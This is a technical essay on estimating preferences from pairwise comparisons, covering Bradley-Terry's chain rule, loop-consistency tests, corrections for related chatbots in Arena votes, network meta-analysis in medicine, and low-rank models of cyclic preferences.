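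Fitting one line to many pairs can reveal an error too small to detect in any single pair. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, so it helps to fit separate lines for different kinds of pairs.

### Test each loop

A loop is a closed path in the comparison graph, such as A to B to C and back to A. If scores exist, the log-odds around the loop add up to zero, apart from chance. Suppose the indirect estimate gives A a 92% chance of beating C, but when judges compare the two directly, A wins 85 times out of 100.

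| Evidence on A against C | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through B and D | 2.44 | 0.063 |
| Head-to-head | 1.73 | 0.078 |
| Difference | 0.71 | 0.141 |

The standard error of the difference is √0.141 = 0.38, so the discrepancy is 1.89 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 6% of the time, so it is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

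The 95% interval for the discrepancy runs from −0.03 to 1.45, so the indirect odds could be about right or more than four times too high. The result therefore doesn't show that the chain rule works for A and C. If the true discrepancy were 0.71, a test with this much data would detect it less than half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true probability of preferring A to C would have to be about 81% instead of the predicted 92%.

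Comparing A with C more often is an inefficient way to improve the test, because the indirect estimate has its own error. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.71 with 80% probability would take either more than 4,000 comparisons of A with C or about 220 on each of the five links. Medical researchers run the same test on chains of trials, and Veroniki (2014) found in a simulation study that the test has low power for a typical loop.

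Averaging the chain-rule and head-to-head estimates would give p(A over C) as 0.89, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.92. This interval is narrower than either estimate's own, but it is misleading if the two estimates differ by more than chance. The head-to-head estimate of 0.85, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.91, is safer because it doesn't depend on the chain rule.

We could also test the loops through B and through D separately. The discrepancies are 0.75 and 0.66, but they aren't independent evidence, because both use the same 100 comparisons of A with C. In large graphs, many more loops share comparisons. A complete graph of 129 options contains 349,504 triangles, and about 5% would fail the test by chance even if the model were perfect. It is more useful to check whether clearly more than 5% fail, and whether the failures share a link.

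### Votes between related chatbots

Bakshi and colleagues ran the regression and the held-out tests on 1,799,991 Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They expected Bradley-Terry to fail for closely related models. Before looking at any votes, they used public information to label each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated models.

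They also fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition. A multiplier above 1 means that votes are more decisive than the scores imply.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Slope of direct on indirect log-odds | Fitted multiplier | 95% interval for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
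| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 0.99 | 1 | |

For unrelated models, the chain rule works well on average. It understates preferences between related models, and the error is larger the more closely they are related. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%.

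The results of the larger and smaller versions of Llama 3 against other models imply that the larger one should beat the smaller one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. The standard error of that share is about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference.

Arena often tests a new model heavily just after launch, frequently against its predecessor. This could have produced a similar pattern, but fitting separate scores for every week hardly changed the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The multipliers depend more on how ties are counted. The main analysis drops ties. Counting each one as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, because related models tie more often than unrelated ones and the half-win rule moves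 their results closer to even.

A newer set of 135,634 votes from 2025, on 53 models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differ from 1, but their individual intervals are wide. In these data, similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that the family labels added almost nothing. In votes from the summer of 2024, the labels still helped predict decisive votes after accounting for wording or formatting. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than wording or formatting in both sets.

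### A small correction beats flexible rivals

A model that knows which pairs are related should predict their votes better. Bakshi and colleagues added six numbers to Bradley-Terry: one multiplier for decisiveness and one for ties in each of the three kinds of related pair. They compared this correction with three more flexible rivals that had to discover special pairs from the votes alone:

- a model with four extra numbers per chatbot to describe how its results vary together with those of others;
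- a model with four extra numbers per chatbot that allows circular preferences;
- a model with a separate multiplier for every pair, and a penalty to keep the multipliers under control.

The small correction beat all three alternatives on randomly held-out votes, on later votes and on whole held-out pairs. The alternatives were almost no better than plain Bradley-Terry on random votes and did worse than it on held-out pairs. When the researchers also gave the first alternative the six family numbers, it roughly matched the small correction on the larger data set, so this outside information accounts for most of the improvement.

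Most of the gain came from predicting ties. The plain model's log loss is about 1.05 per vote when a tie counts as a third possible result. On held-out pairs of related models, the correction lowered this by about 0.008, and almost none of that came from the decisiveness multipliers. On votes with a winner, the multipliers lowered the loss by only 0.0002, but they brought the slope of actual on predicted log-odds from 1.09 to 1.03. Log loss is again insensitive to this improvement because, at the small gaps typical of related models, a 10% error in the log-odds changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point.

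It is less certain whether the correction works on new models. In another test, the correction was estimated from the 2024 votes and applied unchanged to related models in the 2025 data. The estimated improvement in log loss on votes with a winner was 0.00014 per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017, which is inconclusive. The correction was also too strong, making the predictions slightly too extreme. A correction based on the similarity of the answers was better calibrated, bringing the slope from 1.11 to 1.00, but its improvement in log loss was also uncertain.

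The correction hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The average model moves by 2.2 points on Arena's rating scale, and the largest move is 8 points, which changes the win probability in an even match by about one percentage point. No two related models swap places.

The error matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between the two were enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. When the new model was instead compared with unrelated opponents, the plain model's estimate of that win rate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes it used.

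### Similar options share the judge's errors

Thurstone's general law offers one explanation for the multipliers, because a judge's impressions of two similar answers tend to fluctuate together. At a moment when a voter prefers bullet points, both answers from related models may seem better. This shared effect cancels when the voter compares them, so a small difference in quality decides the vote more reliably.

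Suppose all impressions fluctuate by the same amount and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in a pair. The standard deviation of their difference is proportional to √(1 − ρ), so compared with unrelated pairs, whose correlation is ρ₀, the score gap counts for more by a factor of

k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) )

If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between impressions of different versions of one model. If impressions of unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between versions rises to 0.63. These values are approximate because the formula assumes a normal distribution, while the multipliers come from a Bradley-Terry fit.

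The child's choice between two bicycles and a pony follows the same pattern, which also explains why the direction of the error depends on the path. Estimating the preference between two related options through unrelated ones gives a result too close to even. A chain of closely related options that ends at an unrelated one can overstate the preference between its two ends.

Human ratings provide some direct evidence of shared fluctuations. In the PRISM data set, 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on the same screen. After adjusting for each model's average rating, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of the same model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. The 0.50 figure comes from only two pairs of versions.

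Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers from a single chatbot. The evidence is inconclusive on whether these pairs show the strongest effect, as might be expected. In human judgements of summaries, two samples from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but only 1.02 in the part of the data originally used for training. Choices were also less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

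### Mixed populations

The chain rule can fail even if every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose answer A is correct and includes an example, B is correct but has no example, and C is incorrect and has no example. Half of the judges care only about examples and give A, B and C scores of 4, 0 and 0. The other half care only about errors and give them scores of 0, 0 and −4.

Judges who care about examples prefer A to B 98% of the time and choose evenly between B and C. Judges who care about errors choose evenly between A and B and prefer B to C 98% of the time. Averaged over the two groups, A beats B 74% of the time, and so does B against C. The odds for each pair are therefore about 2.86, and the chain rule predicts odds of about 8.2 for A against C, or 89%. In fact, both groups prefer A to C 98% of the time, so C wins one comparison in 56, not the one in nine that the prediction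 implies.

A different population of judges can produce the same results on both links but an error in the opposite direction. Suppose half the judges give the answers scores of 4, 0 and −4, and the other half choose at random.

| Scores for A, B, C in each half | A over B | B over C | A over C, predicted | A over C, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −4) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
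| (4, 0, −4) and (0, 0, 0) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

More votes on the two links can't distinguish these populations unless we also know who cast them. If we know the groups, we can apply the chain rule within each group and then average the resulting probabilities. Averaging the scores first would give A a lead of 4 over C in both populations. That implies a 98% preference for A, which is far too high for the second population.

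Mixing also changes how a preference probability relates to how much people like each option. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer X to Y, with a score gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer Y, with a gap of 4. X wins 52% of the votes, but Y's average score is 0.5 higher. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that even unlimited users can't reveal which option has the higher average score if each makes only one comparison. The same person has to repeat the comparison on the same task. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score that the ranking has to resolve. But even a few repeats can be hard to get. In January 2024, Arena's data averaged fewer than three votes per user across all models and tasks.

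Pooled votes can mix different tasks as well as different people. If two related chatbots are both good at code and poor at poetry, pooling votes over prompts could make them look like an exception to Bradley-Terry even if every vote followed it. To check this, Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each chatbot a separate score for each topic. The multipliers for related models rose instead of disappearing, although 20 topics can't capture every difference between prompts.

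Their experiment with language models as judges suggests that mixing contributes to the error. Four judges chose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. The researchers replaced an unrelated answer in a set of three with a near-copy of one of the other two. If scores alone determined choices, this would not affect the odds between those two. When the researchers pooled votes over prompts, the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it copied, raising the log-odds of the other answer over the copied one by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). We can't tell from the Arena votes how much of the error comes from shared fluctuations and how much from mixing.

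### What medicine learned

Medical researchers have compared direct and indirect estimates for longer than leaderboard operators have. For three treatments, they usually use the common-comparator method, which estimates how A compares with B from trials of A against C and of B against C. The result of each trial is often an odds ratio, the odds of some outcome with one treatment divided by the odds with the other. The logarithms of these ratios add along a chain of comparisons, as the log-odds of preferences do.

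*Introduction to network meta-analysis* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) gives an example on preventing deaths among premature infants. Compared with placebo, the odds ratio for death was 0.94 with lactoferrin, a milk protein, and 0.67 with a mixture of probiotic strains. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.40 for lactoferrin compared with the probiotics, so the probiotics look better. The full analysis, which also used trials of other treatments, gave 1.44.

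The method uses only differences measured within a trial, which keeps the benefit of random assignment. It still requires the two sets of trials to be similar in anything that changes how well the treatments work. If the lactoferrin trials had enrolled sicker infants, for example, the comparison could be wrong even if every trial was perfect. The same problem can arise in preference data if experts judged one link and casual visitors judged another, or if the prompts differed.

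For a long time, reviewers rarely checked whether indirect estimates agreed with direct comparisons. Donegan, Williamson and colleagues (2010) examined 43 reviews in *Indirect Comparisons* and found that only 11 stated the similarity assumption. Of the 17 that had both direct and indirect evidence on the same treatments, six checked whether the two agreed. Judging similarity from the trials' descriptions doesn't replace that check. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) found in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* that such ratings predict disagreement poorly.

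Three large surveys have measured how often direct and indirect evidence disagree:

| Survey | Evidence | Significant disagreement at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 112 loops of three treatments | 14% of loops |
| 2013 | 40 networks containing 303 loops | 2% to 9% of loops, about one network in eight |
| 2021 | 201 networks | 14% of networks |

The survey in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2011) covered 1,552 trials with 478,775 patients. Its 14% rate of disagreement (95% interval 9% to 22%) is well above the 5% expected by chance. Where one treatment was newer or more intense than the other, the indirect estimates showed no clear tendency to favour either side, so a single correction like the Arena multipliers would not have fixed the disagreements.

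The survey also illustrates the risk of combining evidence too early. In 39 loops, the direct trials alone showed a significant difference between the treatments, but 14 of those differences were no longer significant after Song and colleagues added the indirect evidence. This happened even though more data usually makes a result more precise, because the two kinds of evidence often conflicted.

*Evaluation of inconsistency in networks of interventions* (2013) found fewer failures per loop, and the rate depended on how the analysis measured effects and allowed for variation between trials. A network usually has several loops, so the share of networks with at least one failure can be higher than the share of loops that fail.

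*Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues, 2021), the largest survey, applied one overall test to each network and found evidence of inconsistency in 14% of them. Because the test misses some inconsistent networks and wrongly flags some sound ones, the survey also estimated how many networks are truly inconsistent. If the test detects 80% of inconsistent networks and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the true rate would be 12%. If it detects only half of the inconsistent networks, the true rate would be 20%.

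Song and colleagues found more disagreement when the outcome was a subjective assessment, which would be a bad sign for preference data. The later survey found no such pattern. Neither survey's rate applies directly to judges or chatbots, but both show that when data are sparse, a loop test that finds no inconsistency is only weak reassurance.

When a loop fails, reviewers look for a trial that differs from the others. *Network meta-analysis of the efficacy of different exercise therapies*, a review of exercise for knee arthritis, found one inconsistent loop for muscle strength. The inconsistency was no longer significant after the reviewers removed a four-week trial that combined yoga with gait training. They point out that this identifies an influential trial but doesn't prove why the loop failed. Removing data until a test passes can also hide a real problem, so reviewers should report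 the results with and without the trial.

### Testing a pair that never met

The loop test needs a head-to-head result. For a pair without one, we can still check whether different paths between the two options give similar odds. In the altered four-option data from the section on error, the path from A to C through B gave odds of 7, but the path through D gave about 25.

Tahmasebi, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta-Analysis*, extend this idea to graphs with many overlapping paths:

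1. List the paths between the two options, following the direction in which evidence flows through the network.
2. Add up the estimates along each path to get its effect, and add up the variances to get its variance.
3. For every two paths, add up the variances of the links they share, which gives their covariance.
4. Drop any path that is a combination of the others, because it adds no information.
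5. Measure how far the remaining path estimates lie from the overall estimate, allowing for their variances and covariances.

If the paths agree, the total, called Q, should follow a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of remaining paths minus one.

The method can also reveal a conflict that a comparison of direct and indirect evidence would miss. Suppose A and C in the altered data were compared directly and A won 91 times out of 100. The pooled indirect estimate is also about 91%, so the two kinds of evidence seem to agree, but only because one path's estimate is too low and the other's is too high. In a made-up example with the same structure, Tahmasebi and colleagues got a p-value of 1 from the standard comparison and 0.003 from the path test.

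The real example compares a common class of antidepressants with usual care plus education about the illness, two treatments for depression that no trial had tested against each other. There were 49 paths between them, of which 11 were independent. The estimated log odds ratios ranged from −0.06 to 1.50, so some paths implied almost no difference between the treatments, while others implied odds more than four times as high for one as for the other. Q was 9.45 with 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.49).

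The test therefore found no significant conflict, but the wide range of estimates shows that the data could rule out little. Spreading the evidence over 11 paths also makes it harder to detect a conflict that affects only one or two of them. Tahmasebi and colleagues recommend also looking at the differences between individual paths, which they display as a grid of shaded squares. Even close agreement wouldn't prove the estimate right, because all the paths can share an error. In the Arena data, comparisons through many unrelated opponents could give similar odds between two versions of a chatbot, all of them too close to even.

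## Estimating when preferences can run in cycles

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C are 3 × 3 = 9, so A should beat C 90% of the time. But the three options might work like rock, paper and scissors, each beating the next 75% of the time, in which case A would beat C only 25% of the time. Both values fit the two observed pairs exactly, as does any other value of p(A over C).

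An analyst who does not assume transitivity therefore needs another assumption to estimate the missing pair. The usual assumption is that a few hidden traits account for all the preferences.

### Low-rank tables of log-odds

Write m_ij for the log-odds that option i beats option j, and put these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each option. Because m_ji = −m_ij, mathematicians call such a table a skew-symmetric matrix. For the cycle, it looks like this:

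| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| B | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| C | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built by adding up multiples of the others. The three rows here add up to zero, so any two give the third, and the rank is 2. A Bradley-Terry table also has rank 2 (unless all the scores are equal), because each row combines the list of scores with a constant. The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even, so 2 is the lowest rank that allows any preferences.

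A rank-2 table gives each option two coordinates, u and v, in place of one score:

m_ij = u_i v_j − v_i u_j

If every v is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with u as the score. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1.13 around the origin produces the cycle.

Two coordinates don't always produce cycles. If every v is positive, the formula can be written as v_i v_j × (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j), so the ratio u/v ranks the options and the v's affect only how strong each preference is. Cycles occur only if the points surround the origin.

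### Several coordinates per option

The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, extends the formula to more traits. Each option has a list of numbers for its attacking traits, called its blade, and another for its defensive traits, called its chest. The log-odds of i over j are the dot product of i's blade and j's chest, minus the dot product of j's blade and i's chest. With K numbers in each list, the table of log-odds has rank at most 2K.

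In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to compute the coordinates of chatbot answers from their text. Their general preference model groups the coordinates in pairs, applies the u and v formula to each pair, and adds up the results with weights that depend on the prompt. Because the coordinates come from the text, the model can predict preferences between answers that nobody has judged, as an ordinary reward model does. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which builds on this model, associates cycles with more than two coordinates, but the circle above shows that two can be enough.

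Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that gives each of n answers 2n coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds. That many coordinates do not constrain the table, so a model can predict a missing pair only if it uses few coordinates or gets the missing information from the text.

The model correctly predicted 100% of preferences on four data sets in which preferences ran in a cycle through criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Any ranking gets at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so a model that ranks options by score could not have exceeded about 67% if the three kinds of pair were equally common. The model can learn cycles that researchers put into the data, but these tests did not measure whether ordinary judgements contain cycles.

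On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each RewardBench item has one better and one worse answer, so a score model could in principle get every item right. The gains must therefore come from something other than cycles in the test, perhaps easier training.

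### Which comparisons fix a missing pair

Low rank can't settle the opening example, because every skew-symmetric table for three options has rank 2 or less. With four options, rank 2 imposes one equation:

m_AB × m_CD − m_AC × m_BD + m_AD × m_BC = 0

Substituting the four observed log-odds from the four-option data gives m_AC × m_BD = −1.63. This equation fixes the product of the two missing log-odds but doesn't determine either one. The Bradley-Terry estimates, 2.44 for A over C and −0.66 for B over D, nearly satisfy it. Reversing both signs satisfies it equally well, but then C beats A 92% of the time.

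Now suppose judges also compare B with D 100 times. The equation gives a single value for A over C, but it changes drastically with the new result:

| D's wins over B in 100 | p(A over C), rank 2 |
|---|---|
| 66 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.98 |
| 50 | no solution |
| 40 | 0.02 |

The equation divides by the log-odds of B over D, so a nearly even result between B and D magnifies every error. Even with 66 wins for D, the standard error for A over C is about 1.25 in log-odds, five times the Bradley-Terry standard error. The approximate 95% interval for the probability that A is preferred to C runs from 0.50 to 0.99. One hundred direct comparisons of A with C would estimate this probability to within about five percentage points.

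The same problem affects larger designs. Suppose the options are split into two groups, and judges make every comparison between the groups but none within them. For a score model, this is one of the most efficient designs. Under a rank-2 model, the data determine the log-odds within each group only up to an unknown multiplier, and one group's multiplier is the inverse of the other's. The multiplier can be negative, so the data don't even show which of two options in the same group people prefer. One comparison within a group is usually enough to determine the multiplier, provided its result isn't close to even.

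In general, a score model needs at least n − 1 compared pairs, and a rank-2 model needs at least 2n − 3. For rank 2k the minimum is k(2n − 2k − 1):

| Options | Scores | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 197 | 390 | 764 | 4,950 |
| 427 | 426 | 851 | 1,698 | 3,380 | 90,951 |

These minimums assume unlimited comparisons of each pair, and they are enough only if the pairs are well chosen. For instance, comparisons with a single opponent can't fix both of an option's coordinates. *Completion of tree metrics and rank-2 matrices* (Bernstein, 2016) gives the exact condition for rank 2. A set of 2n − 3 pairs determines a typical table, up to a finite number of alternatives, exactly when every link in the comparison graph can be given an arrow without creating either of two patterns. The first is a loop that follows the arrows all the way round. The second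 is a closed route that uses no link twice and whose arrows alternate between forwards and backwards. Bernstein knew of no fast method that always decides whether such arrows exist, but randomised tests are fast.

### Lee and Chen's estimator

Real preferences probably have a few strong traits and many weak ones, so an exact rank may be too rigid. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) instead limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of a separate pattern in the table. A small nuclear norm allows many patterns as long as most of them are weak.

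They maximise the ordinary likelihood of the wins and losses over all skew-symmetric tables whose nuclear norm is at most C × n, where n is the number of options. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It changes the log-odds in the direction that raises the likelihood.
2. If the nuclear norm is now too large, it subtracts the same amount from every singular value, sets any negative results to zero, and rebuilds the table.

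The likelihood has no false peaks, so the method can't get stuck at a poor solution. The limit also keeps the estimates finite when an option has never lost. The analyst chooses C by testing several values on comparisons left out of the fit.

With few options, the estimates for missing pairs depend mostly on the limit. For three options, the nuclear norm is twice the square root of the sum of the three squared log-odds, so it is smallest when the missing log-odds are 0. In the opening example, a limit tight enough to matter would put p(A over C) at 0.5, which differs from both the Bradley-Terry estimate and the value a cycle would give. In the four-option data, every value from 0.22 to 0.78 is compatible with the smallest possible nuclear norm. The method is meant for hundreds or thousands of options, where comparing each option with many others reveals its traits.

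Lee and Chen's theory assumes that judges compare all pairs at roughly the same rate, p, which can fall as low as a constant times (ln n)/n. Below that level, the comparison graph would probably be disconnected. The squared error, averaged over the whole table of probabilities, is then very likely to be at most

constant × C / √(np)

They also prove that no method can beat this rate on the hardest tables within the nuclear-norm limit. Since np is proportional to the number of comparisons per option, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many comparisons, compared with about twice as many under strong transitivity.

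The minimum rate is too low to guarantee a useful estimate. With 2,000 options and np = ln n, the error bound is 0.36 × C, where C is an unknown constant, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

Lee and Chen describe their framework as, to their knowledge, the first for cyclic preferences with a rigorous error analysis, but *Recovery Guarantees for Time-varying Pairwise Comparison Matrices with Non-transitivity* (2021) had already bounded the error for low-rank tables that change over time, using noisy measurements of their entries. Lee and Chen advance on this by working directly with wins and losses and proving a matching lower bound.

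Lee and Chen also prove a bound that covers every pair, not just the average, but it requires an exact low rank and a comparison rate of at least a constant times (ln n)/n^(1/3). For 2,000 options, that rate is about 60% before multiplying by the constant. They leave confidence intervals for single pairs to future work.

In the paper's simulations, with 500 to 2,000 options and ranks from 2 to 20, the new method had a lower error than Bradley-Terry in every setting. Its error fell as options were added, while Bradley-Terry's hardly changed. The test strongly favoured the new method, because the simulated tables were random and had almost no overall ranking, which score models like Bradley-Terry rely on. The new method was also much slower, taking nearly five hours for one fit in the hardest setting, compared with about a second for Bradley-Terry.

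### Results on real games

Lee and Chen tested both models on professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and in men's tennis. They set aside 30% of the match records for testing.

| Game | Players | Pairs that met in training | Correct winners, Lee and Chen | Correct winners, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

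The log-likelihoods of the test matches favour the same model in each game. But the printed totals are puzzling, because predicting 50% for every match would apparently have scored much better than either model. The percentages of winners predicted correctly are easier to interpret.

A cyclic explanation is plausible for StarCraft II, where players choose among units that counter one another. By contrast, Lee and Chen point out that tennis professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness.

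They also report that 70% of all triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. Their condition is strong transitivity, which a triple can violate without forming a cycle, so the share of triples that form cycles may be lower. The figure also comes from estimated probabilities, mostly for players who never met. If the log-odds in the table were independent random numbers, 75% of triples would violate the condition, so noise in the estimates could also produce a high figure.

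Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found the opposite for StarCraft. They predicted each game using only earlier ones, and compared three methods: the one-number Elo rating, a vector rating that allows cycles, and each pair's own past win rate. The table gives the average log loss (lower is better) for four of their eight data sets.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Vector rating | Pair's own record |
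|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Arena chatbots | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Statistical tests rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight data sets, but on seven of them the best predictions still came from some method that gives each option a single number as its rating. The exception was the data set for the card game Hearthstone, which covered 27 types of deck with an average of 178 games per pair.

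Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into the loss a model would have even with its best possible parameters and the loss added by learning those parameters from the data. A vector rating reduces the first part but raises the second, so it lowers the total only when data are plentiful. In their simulations, shifts in players' skills and matches between similar players also worsened the vector rating's performance more than Elo's.

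The two StarCraft results may differ because the studies tested their models differently. Lee and Chen's model ignores dates, and their training data could include other matches between the same two players, including matches played after the test match. A flexible model can benefit from memorizing those results, but this doesn't help it predict matches between players who never met. The two studies also used different fitting methods and different sets of players. Neither reports separate figures for pairs without earlier matches, so neither directly measures how accurate indirect estimates are.

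### Are votes on chatbots cyclic?

In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in votes on language models. Their platform shows users of ordinary apps two or three answers during a conversation and asks them to pick the best. By July 2025 it had collected 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models. The researchers fitted the model with two coordinates, u and v, to a random sample of these data and to public votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They kept only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons.

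The v's were all close to 1 in the Inclusion Arena data, as Bradley-Terry requires, but the points were more spread out in the Chatbot Arena data. Wang and colleagues conclude that their Inclusion Arena votes are more transitive and that Chatbot Arena's may contain cycles.

The evidence for cycles is weak because it consists of two plots, without a statistical test or margins of error. Unequal v's can also mean that some pairs are more decisive than their scores imply while the ranking stays intact, as Bakshi and colleagues found for related models. Stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other by the same factor changes the plot but none of the predicted probabilities.

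If the difference is real, the mix of tasks might explain it, because pooling preferences across tasks can produce cycles, just as pooling them across people can. About 98% of Inclusion Arena's comparisons came from one app, while Chatbot Arena's visitors could ask about anything.

### Choosing a method

A flexible model is worth trying when loops in the comparison graph are inconsistent clearly more often than chance would allow, there is a reason to expect cycles (such as strategies that counter one another), and each option has many more opponents than coordinates in the model. The model should also beat Bradley-Terry on pairs whose comparisons were all held out before it is used to estimate missing pairs. On Arena votes, the small correction for related language models passed this test, but the flexible models did not.

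If preferences run in cycles, no single ranking describes them. An analyst can still rank options by their average preference probability against a stated set of opponents. Lee and Chen prove that their method can identify the top options by this measure when the gaps are large enough.

An interval is better than a single estimate when loops violate the chain rule but there are too few data to fit a flexible model. The compared triangles show how far log-odds typically depart from the chain rule, after subtracting the part due to sampling error. The analyst can add the variance of those departures to the variance of the indirect estimate. In the opening example, suppose the departures have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two observed shares are exact. The 95% interval for p(A over C) is 0.77 to 0.96. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.15 to 0.998, so the indirect data provide almost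 no information about that probability. This method assumes that the missing pair resembles the compared ones. If strong transitivity is still believable, the analyst can use its bounds instead.

When a decision depends on only a few pairs, it usually takes less work to compare them directly. Ten comparisons of A with C would be enough to distinguish the two explanations in the opening example. A will win at least six of the ten more than 99% of the time if the true probability is 0.90, but only 2% of the time if it is 0.25.
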